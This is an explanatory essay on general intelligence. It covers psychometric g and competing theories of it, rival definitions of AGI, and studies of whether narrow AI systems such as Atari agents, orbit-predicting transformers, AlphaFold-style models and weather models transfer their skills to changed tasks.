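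Critics such as Robert Sternberg object that g gives too much weight to analytical reasoning and too little to creative and practical reasoning. A test battery can measure only the abilities its designers included tests for.

A less obvious limit is that g describes differences between people and has no natural zero. If everyone in a country became twice as good at every test, the correlations between tests would stay the same, and so would the share of variance that g carries. g also doesn't measure how many abilities a person has. Someone who can do only a few things, all of them badly, still has a place on the scale. In everyday speech and most talk about AI, "general intelligence" means being able to handle many kinds of task, but Krakauer points out that the psychologists' term refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many there are. Calculating g requires a group of test-takers,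 so researchers looking for a general factor in AI have to compare many models.

### Whether g causes anything

The predictions don't require g to be a thing in the brain. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical component, from psychological g, a real capacity that would explain why the tests correlate. The existence of psychometric g is hardly in dispute, but psychological g is a hypothesis.

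If g is like a consumer price index, an intelligence score is a result of how well someone does on the various tests, not the cause. The index summarises many prices and can help to predict wage demands, but it goes up because rent and bread cost more.

Researchers who attribute g to a single underlying capacity have suggested several candidates, including Spearman's "mental energy", the speed or efficiency of the nervous system, and a network linking the frontal and parietal areas of the brain. A single capacity is the simplest explanation, and it readily accounts for the finding that different test batteries yield nearly the same g. But according to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, a century of research has produced no agreement on where g comes from, how it works in the brain or how it develops.

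Godfrey Thomson proposed a different explanation in 1916. He thought that the mind has a great many small processes, that each test draws on a sample of them, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. The following example takes the idea to an extreme. Six processes, a to f, are completely independent, so being good at one says nothing about being good at another. A person's score on each test is the sum of three of them:

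| Test | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Arithmetic | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Memory | | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Rotation | | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |

Any two tests share exactly one of the three processes that each uses. If all six processes vary equally, every correlation is ⅓. The first eigenvalue is then 1 + 3 × ⅓ = 2, so the first component carries 50% of the variance, well within the range found in people. Yet no process contributes to more than two of the four tests, and the "general factor" is just the total of all six processes. Factor analysis would fit a single g to these scores perfectly, so the correlations alone are not enough to tell whether the scores have a single cause.

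Thomson could still be wrong about people. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reviews objections from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. If g reflects overlap, complex tests that use many processes should correlate most strongly with it, but some very narrow tests also correlate strongly with it. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards should use many of the same processes, yet scores on the two often correlate only modestly. Brain damage also sometimes takes away one specific ability and leaves the rest intact. A defender can answer some of these objections by changing which processes each test is assumed to use, but a theory that can always be adjusted this way is hard to test.

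According to mutualism, a theory Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, mental abilities start out more or less separate and help each other grow. A teenager with a large vocabulary can follow more difficult arguments, and one who reasons well can work out what an unfamiliar word means. After years of this, the two abilities correlate even if they were unrelated at first.

Mutualism predicts how abilities grow, so researchers can test it by following people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* analysed data from 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with larger vocabularies gained more in matrix reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than either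 a model with a single g or one in which reasoning helps knowledge grow but not the other way round. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8. They also ran simulations to check that, if another model had been true, data of this kind would almost certainly have favoured it.

This is the best direct evidence for any of the rival theories, but it covers only two abilities. The children's vocabularies were also observed rather than experimentally changed, so something else, such as a good school, could have contributed to both kinds of growth.

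Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, resembles Thomson's account but gives some processes a much larger role. Very different tests all require people to control their attention and keep a goal in mind, so these processes act as a bottleneck. A man with an excellent vocabulary who keeps losing track of the instructions will do badly on a verbal test, and on a spatial test for the same reason.

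The evidence on working memory fits this theory well. *Processing speed, working memory, and executive functions* (Frischkorn, Schubert and Hagemann, 2019) cites correlations of 0.70 to 0.90 between working memory and intelligence when researchers combine several tests of each. *Intelligence, creativity, and cognitive control* reports an average of about 0.48 for single tests. The theory also has experimental support, since people took longer to solve matrix problems when they had to remember three digits and count backwards at the same time.

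The theories are compatible. Shared bottlenecks could produce some of the correlation at age six, and abilities that strengthen one another could add to it over the next decade.

### Where switching fits in

Flexible thinking needs its own tests because it is partly distinct from g. In *Not all executive functions are related to intelligence*, Friedman, Miyake and colleagues (2006) found that updating is related to intelligence, while inhibition and shifting are not. The three functions correlate with each other, so someone who is good at shifting might do well on an intelligence test only because they are also good at updating. The researchers therefore measured how each function related to intelligence after controlling for the other two.

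Researchers later separated the abilities in another way. They first estimated a common factor for whatever helps people on all the executive tasks, and then examined what was left over in the updating tasks and in the shifting tasks. The leftover part of shifting turned out to have a slightly negative relation to intelligence. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A cognitive neurogenetic approach to uncovering the structure of executive functions*, compared these parts with the Raven's scores of 924 young Chinese adults, and set their results beside those of an earlier study by Friedman's group:

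| Part of executive function | Correlation with intelligence, Friedman's group | Correlation with Raven's, Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all the tasks | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Specific to updating | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Specific to shifting | −0.24 | −0.07 |

So among people with the same common executive ability, the quicker switchers scored a little lower on intelligence tests. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* describes a trade-off that may explain this, in which the more firmly someone holds on to a goal, the harder it is to let go of it. But a correlation of −0.07 accounts for only half a percent of the variance, which is too little to support strong conclusions.

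Studies that do find a link between switching and intelligence can easily be misleading. Rey-Mermet, Gade and colleagues (2019), in *Is executive control related to working memory capacity and fluid intelligence?*, give the example of two people who each take 1.5 times as long on hard trials as on easy ones. The faster person goes from 400 to 600 milliseconds and the slower one from 600 to 900. Subtraction gives differences of 200 and 300 milliseconds, so the slower person seems to have worse control, although both slowed down in the same proportion. The example concerned inhibition, but researchers calculate switch costs the same way. Since slower people also tend to score lower on intelligence tests, switch costs can correlate with intelligence even when flexibility has nothing to do with it.

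Researchers in two German studies tried to avoid this problem. Frischkorn and colleagues gave 101 adults a task in which they judged either a digit's size or whether it was odd or even, depending on its colour. The researchers separated each person's general performance from how much switching between the two judgements worsened it, and only general performance was related to intelligence.

In *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake* (2024), Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues estimated how fast people took in information during nine executive tasks, using a mathematical model that treats each decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. A single factor covered all nine tasks, with no significant variance left over for shifting between tasks, and it correlated at 0.43 with intelligence. The researchers then added three very simple tasks that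 require hardly any executive control. Speed on these tasks completely explained the common factor. On this account, more intelligent people are better at shifting between tasks because they take in information faster on every task.

Some evidence points the other way. In children the executive functions seem harder to tell apart, and *A unitary executive function predicts intelligence in children* (2012) treats them as one ability that does predict intelligence. *Working Memory and Executive Attention* argues that fluid intelligence tests mainly reflect the ability to disengage from information that is no longer useful. That sounds very much like flexibility. In the Raven-style item above, it might mean dropping the idea that dots depend on shape. But it may not be the ability that switching tasks measure, because people doing those tasks are told when to change, while nobody tells the solver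 of a Raven-style item that the first idea was wrong.

The evidence suggests that general intelligence (g) and adults' ability to switch between tasks they already know are not the same ability. Either switching is a separate skill almost unrelated to g, or it mostly reflects general speed, as Löffler and colleagues argue. Even in their data, that speed shares only about a fifth of its variance with intelligence, so an intelligence score is a poor substitute for a test of switching.

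## Choosing a definition of general intelligence for machines

Because g only compares test-takers with one another, AI researchers have written their own definitions of general intelligence that can be applied to a single machine. Whether a system qualifies depends heavily on the definition used. For example, the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached different conclusions about much the same models. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might need one or two more breakthroughs. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that AI was already starting to move past AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported.

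Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that definitions of general intelligence differ in two ways. Some require that a system can already do the tasks, while others require that it can learn them. Definitions also differ in which tasks count, from everything to the important things that people can do.

### A score over every possible environment

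*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the broadest definition, in which intelligence is how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter wanted one absolute scale for people, dogs, robots and chatbots, and they distilled this definition from experts' informal ones.

An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever returns observations and a numerical reward in response. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a reward for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

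The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is a weighted sum of its results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
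- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A trillion random digits have high complexity, because the program has to list nearly all of them.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every additional bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose that there were only three environments, and that a specialist had mastered the most complex one while a generalist was mediocre at the other two:

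| Complexity K | Weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The generalist scores 1/16 + 1/64, or about 0.078, which is 80 times as much. Real chess takes far more than 10 bits to describe, so Deep Blue's skill at it adds almost nothing to its score. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would rank below a crude learner that only keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

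Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, a tester has to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will ever stop. Legg and Veness worked on approximating Υ in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but they acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

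The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is preferable. Intelligence tests rely on it too, for example when they expect 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. This is a serious objection, since the weights largely determine which agent scores highest, as in the table above. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between reasonable languages changes K by only a small constant, but a difference of even 10 bits would change a weight by a factor of about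 a thousand.

The measure is also hard to use for comparing machines with people, because nobody knows how people would score. Legg and Hutter themselves suspect that the human brain, much of which handles information from the senses, might not do especially well against some learning algorithms.

### How efficiently a system learns

Υ depends only on results, so an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence.

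Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that results alone are a misleading measure of intelligence because developers can produce skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. It is reasonable to think a woman who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and she must have learned it with abilities that would help her learn many other things. The same inference fails for a program that became good at chess in some other way.

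Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, which he calls its scope. Three further terms matter:

- Priors are what the system already has, before training, that helps with the task.
- Experience is the relevant information it receives during training, as long as that information is new to it. Further repetition doesn't count once the learner has nothing left to learn from it.
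- Generalisation difficulty is how far the simplest solution that fits the training examples has to change before it works in the test.

In his example of generalisation difficulty, a learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "positive numbers are true" fits both, but it fails if the test includes −0.1 labelled "true". Copying the label of the nearest known number would give the right answer. The generalisation difficulty would be zero if the simplest rule that fits the training examples were also good enough for the test.

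Each task then contributes roughly this much to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over the tasks in the scope and gives more weight to tasks that people value more.

For example, suppose Maya and Tom learn a new card game and end up winning equally often, but Maya needed 10 practice hands and Tom needed 10,000. For simplicity, each hand counts as one unit of experience. If both started with prior knowledge worth 10 units, Maya's total is 20 and Tom's is 10,010, so she learned about 500 times as efficiently. But if Maya grew up playing a nearly identical game, her prior knowledge might be worth 10,000 units. Her total would then be the same as Tom's, and she would no longer have an advantage. The full formula would put her behind Tom, because the game requires less generalisation from someone who already knows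 most of the answer.

By this standard, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games count heavily against its training procedure, not the finished network, since Chollet regards a network that only plays as a product of intelligence rather than as something intelligent.

Language models are harder to classify because they are products of training but can also learn from examples in their input. What a model absorbed in pre-training belongs in the formula's denominator, whether it is called priors or experience, but nobody knows how much of it is relevant to a given task. Chollet concedes that measuring priors fully is generally impractical, and his formula uses the same uncomputable kind of complexity as Υ. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, and he designed a set of puzzles that should require little beyond what people know from birth about objects, goals, small numbers and space.

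Defining intelligence as efficient learning fits a common intuition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* notes that people tend to call children gifted when they learn fast, rather than when they know many facts. But an old judge who takes months to learn a new computer system may still reason superbly about a difficult case. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built on this definition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

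### Breadth, skill and paid work

Many developers care more about what a system can do than about how it became capable. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, in *Position*), the scheme that placed Deep Blue and AlphaGo among the narrow systems, defines its levels by comparison with people. An Emerging system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and a Virtuoso one the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everybody. "Skilled" means that the people in the comparison group have the relevant skill, so a model's English essays are compared only with those of people who are fluent and literate in English.

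Morris and colleagues count a system as general at a given level only if it performs at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI rather than Competent AGI, because the chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but not at most other tasks.

The scheme is easy to understand and allows for partial success, but it leaves open which tasks belong on the list and how many a system must master. If a model matches the median skilled adult on 80 tasks out of 100, it has mastered "most" of them and so looks like a Competent AGI. But Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%, and they decline to fix a number. With a threshold of 90%, the same model would be only Emerging.

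The choice of tasks can matter just as much. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, proposed a test in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. A language model without a body fails this test, but that failure doesn't count under the Levels. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed taking the tasks from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as AI that can work largely on its own and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Morris and colleagues like that this definition focuses on what a system achieves, which could potentially be measured in money. They object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that a system might be capable of a job but not do it for legal or social reasons. For example, a hospital might not be allowed to let an AI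 system prescribe drugs, even if the system prescribed them well. Goldfeder and colleagues consider the definition impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing. AI itself could also change the list, since work that a machine does for almost nothing may stop being economically valuable.

Economic definitions are useful for predicting effects on jobs, but they are a poor guide to whether a system has an ability that people have. No single person outperforms other people at most kinds of paid work, so nobody would have general intelligence by OpenAI's standard. A good plumber, for example, is usually not also a good tax lawyer, translator and anaesthetist. The Levels have a milder form of the same problem, because a typical adult is well below the median professional in most professions.

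### Whether any intelligence is general

Some researchers think that the general intelligence all these definitions describe does not exist. They base this partly on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorems prove that no method does better than any other on average over all possible problems.

For example, suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences of three digits. The rule "repeat the last digit" is right for four of them (000, 011, 100 and 111), and every other rule is also right for exactly four. A rule can do better only if some sequences are more common than others, and then it is specialised for those.

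Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no system could satisfy a definition that covers everything computable. Legg and Hutter had already answered this in 2007, pointing out that the theorem gives all problems equal weight and their measure does not. Legg and Hutter are right about the theorem, but their answer makes the disputed weights even more important. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each of infinitely many tasks. This argument is less convincing, because tasks can share a method. A child who has learned long addition can add any of infinitely many pairs of numbers without practising each one.

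The other part of the case is that human intelligence isn't general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who co-wrote that paper with three other researchers, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory. The paper similarly argues that Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, is good at chess only by human standards.

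Chollet's examples are better because they show people failing at tasks that closely resemble ones they do well. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They also handle two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all.

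Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that the brain, like today's AI foundation models, is roughly a Turing machine, and could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with the time, memory and attention they actually have.

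On this point LeCun's side has the better argument. Given unlimited time, an ordinary laptop could also learn anything computable by trying every possible program, so this ability can't be what makes people more general than Deep Blue. Hassabis's stronger argument is that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Chollet compares this to the human body, which evolved for running on the savanna but can also climb Mount Everest, though it would not survive on Venus. He calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense, and treats generality as a matter of degree.

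Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "general". Both sides accept that people can learn an unusually wide range of things and that the range has limits. Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the term AGI and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at anything important they do and could also do tasks that people can't. They would measure it mainly by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Speed of adaptation is easier to test than generality across all tasks, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

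### The argument that machines already have it

In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view from LeCun's. They assume that people have general intelligence and argue that, by reasonable standards, some AI systems now have it too.

They consider three tiers of evidence, as Johnson explains in an article from the University of California, San Diego, where three of the four work. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Few people achieve this, so its absence would not show that a system lacks general intelligence. In February 2026, they judged that the leading language models had met the first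 two tiers.

Their argument is persuasive against critics who demand more after every success. If a student did all of this, nobody would ask for further proof of general intelligence. But Chollet's point about chess still applies. A student's achievements are such good evidence because she had little time to practise, while a model may have seen millions of similar problems. A model's breadth and skill are therefore strong evidence that it has general intelligence as the Levels define it, but weaker evidence that it learns efficiently. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same thing.

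Which definition to choose depends on what someone wants to know. An employer who needs a system for a fixed set of tasks can look at its performance on them and ignore how it learned. If the tasks will keep changing in ways nobody can foresee, efficiency of learning is a better guide. The definitions agree that a Go program is not generally intelligent, but they disagree about the strongest models, and even about people:

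| Definition | A Go program | A leading general-purpose model in 2026 | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: results over all computable environments | Very low | No exact score, but probably far above the Go program | Unknown |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skill | Low, as it needs millions of games to learn one game | Disputed, as it learns some tasks from a few examples but only after vast training | High for the tasks people care about |
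| Morris and colleagues: breadth and level of performance | Virtuoso or Superhuman, but narrow | General, and at least Emerging; a higher rating depends on the list of tasks | General, but below Competent in most skilled fields |
| OpenAI: most economically valuable work | No | Depends on which work counts and how much help the model gets | No |
| Chen and colleagues: the same kinds of evidence people accept for each other | No | Yes | Yes |
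| Goldfeder and colleagues: nothing is truly general | Specialised | Specialised to some degree | Specialised, but very adaptable |

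## Changing the task: do narrow systems carry their skill over?

Transfer means using what you learned on one task to do better on another. Psychologists call it near transfer if the tasks are alike, such as two card games, and far transfer if they are not, such as chess and algebra. A Go program can't attempt algebra, so experiments on narrow systems mostly test near transfer.

### People often fail to transfer too

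In 1980 the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a problem about a doctor who wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about 10% of students found it without help.

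Other students first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. Every road to it is mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so he sends small groups down many roads at once. About 75% of these students solved the tumour problem when the experimenters hinted that the story would help, but only about 30% did without the hint. Many people could apply the idea but didn't think of it on their own, although they had just read the story.

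Training one skill also does little for distant ones. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet's 2016 meta-analysis found that children who took chess lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on mathematics and other tests. However, hardly any of the studies gave the comparison children another new activity, so the extra attention may explain the gain. Their 2020 meta-analysis of music lessons found almost no benefit in the studies that had such a comparison group and assigned children at random. Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann reanalysed the data in 2022 and argued that a small benefit remains. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications on working-memory training. People improved at tasks like those they had practised but showed no convincing gain in reasoning, reading or arithmetic.

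Failure at far transfer is therefore a poor reason to call a machine less flexible than a person, and a much weaker one than failure at near transfer.

### Atari games made easier

If a system scores lower after one feature of its task changes, it may have learned the wrong thing, but the new version may also be harder. To rule out the second explanation, the experimenter needs a change that doesn't make the task harder, and should check this by having people try both versions.

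Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, did this with Atari video games from the 1970s and 1980s. Their agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, in this case points in the game. The games' source code isn't public, so the researchers changed them by overwriting the console's memory during play. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of 33 games. They used 32 variations of 17 games to test six algorithms that learn from the pixels on the screen. Each agent had trained on the original game for 200 million frames, about 39 days of non-stop play.

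In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. In one variation, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should make no difference to a player who watches the ball, but most of the agents went from winning easily to losing badly.

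The researchers also recruited 160 people online and analysed the results of 128. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played a changed version for 15 minutes. The table shows average scores before and after the change for these people and for two of the algorithms, PPO and IMPALA:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
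|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: the cars on the road stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: the ice blocks are lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
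| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games they played. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars constantly chased the player in the changed version, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired or had got used to a route that didn't exist in the new maze. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the six algorithms, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

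To compare players, the researchers subtract what random button-pressing would score, since a change can also affect how many points are available:

change = (new score above random − old score above random) ÷ old score above random

Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO's margin over random play fell 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6, while people's rose 55%, from 5.4 to 8.4.

These percentages make people look better than they were. After the change, people scored only about three points higher than PPO, and they had played the original so poorly that they had little skill to lose. They could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the new version, while the agents' weights were fixed. Since everyone played the original first, practice probably accounts for some of the improvement. Skilled players would have been a better comparison, but the researchers avoided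 professional gamers because they might do well at any video game.

Some of the zeros also have a simple explanation. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb up to her child and earns points for punching monkeys on the way. The agents had learned to punch monkeys rather than rescue the child, so they scored nothing when there were no monkeys. This is inflexible, but it doesn't show that the agents were unable to climb.

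Despite its large drops, IMPALA's average over all the variations was still above that of expert human players, because it had been so far ahead in some games. In Breakout, its score fell from 303 to 76 when the player's paddle and the ball turned red, which is still well above the expert score of about 30. Failures were also hard to predict. Stopping the cars in Freeway reduced PPO's score to 8 and left IMPALA's almost unchanged, but when the cars stopped at the edge instead, PPO's score rose to 39 and IMPALA's fell to 11.

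The red boxer result is probably the clearest, since the game was otherwise identical. Most of these algorithms date from 2015 to 2018, so the study applies more to a standard way of training agents than to the strongest systems of 2026. It is strong evidence that a superhuman score from that kind of training can depend on details a person would ignore.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. A system learns to rely on something that goes along with the right answer in training, like the grass in the cow photographs, and fails when the two come apart. Shortcuts are hard to spot from outside. Maps of which parts of the screen influence a Pong agent highlight the ball as well as both paddles, so the agent seems to be watching the right things. (Researchers also look for shortcuts in language models, for instance by altering familiar word problems.)

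### Orbits without a law of gravity

A system can also be accurate in its own task without having learned the principle that would help with related tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planets' orbits would learn anything like Isaac Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler had already described the orbits as ellipses, but Newton's law explained them and also applies to many other problems.

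Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of where planets would go next accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in their positions, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces as examples. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂ ÷ r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A network that had already learned this law should have needed few examples.

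Its answers were poor. The researchers repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), so it didn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct formula every time.

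In the board game Othello, the same researchers found a clue to what such networks learn instead. They took a network that had learned to predict moves and trained it to reproduce the board. It often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on its faulty board often matched those on the real board exactly. The network had apparently kept only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

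Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to how it received positions. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it never learned this well. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added small random errors to the training data so that the network would learn to cope with its own mistakes.

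Their network now predicted orbits better, but it still behaved like Kepler. When it could see the last 100 positions, the researchers could read the measurements of the ellipse almost perfectly from its internal activity, and the force less well. They then let it see only two positions. For a short time step, the laws of motion give roughly

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

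Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so a network limited to two has to work out the acceleration, which depends on gravity. With this limit, the force could be read almost exactly from the network's activity, with a fit of 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.9 without the limit.

Transformers can therefore learn something like Newton's law, but ordinary training does little to encourage this. The network given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to small errors. Liu and colleagues expect the network with the forces to do better in unfamiliar situations, but this is speculation. They showed that the force can be read from that network's activity, which is weaker evidence than showing that the network can use it for a new task.

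### Drug molecules in ruined pockets

Protein predictors are narrow systems with scientific uses. AlphaFold 3 and its rivals can predict how a small molecule, called a ligand, fits into a pocket in a protein, which helps in designing drugs. On a standard test where the programs are given the correct pocket, AlphaFold 3 places more than 93% of ligands correctly, compared with about 60% for a traditional physics-based program.

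Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, ruined the pockets and watched whether the predictions changed. They started with a human protein, CDK2, that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven of the protein's amino acids touch the ATP. The researchers replaced all eleven in three ways and gave the altered proteins to four AI models. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would really stay in the pocket:

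| Replacement for the eleven amino acids | ATP in the pocket, by simulation | What the AI models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four placed ATP correctly |
| Glycine, which is tiny and leaves the pocket almost bare | 42% | All four left ATP in much the same place |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% | Some moved ATP partly, but two left it entirely inside |
| Amino acids with very different size and polarity | 0% | ATP stayed in the original pocket |

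Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The glycine test is weaker evidence than it looks because some binding survives in the simulation, but this doubt doesn't apply to the other two changes.

All four models had been trained on CDK2 with ATP, so the researchers also tested them on a protein that none had been trained on. Three of the four again barely changed their predictions. The researchers then repeated the three changes on 285 proteins with ligands, using only AlphaFold 3. After each change, more than half of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

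Masters and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The models' input includes similar proteins found by a search, as well as the protein's own sequence. Altering eleven amino acids probably doesn't change which proteins the search returns, so much of the input still describes a protein with a working pocket.

The models did adjust to some changes. When the researchers attached more and more methyl groups to a glucose molecule, which should stop it from binding, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of its pocket. Chai-1, another of the models, moved it out after the first methyl group. In the simulation, glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1 seems to have moved it out too early. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, from June 2026, reports a similar problem with predictions of a protein's own shape,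 which stay the same after mutations that should disrupt it.

### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather forecasters need to know whether a model can predict an event more extreme than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, while the others' training data left out Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, either worldwide or in just one ocean region. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

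All the versions were about equally good at predicting ordinary weather around the world, but the one trained without strong storms from anywhere could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. Its skill apparently did not carry over from weaker storms to the strongest. Sun and colleagues report that the model did show promise when its training data included strong storms from a different region, which suggests that its skill could carry over from one ocean to another.

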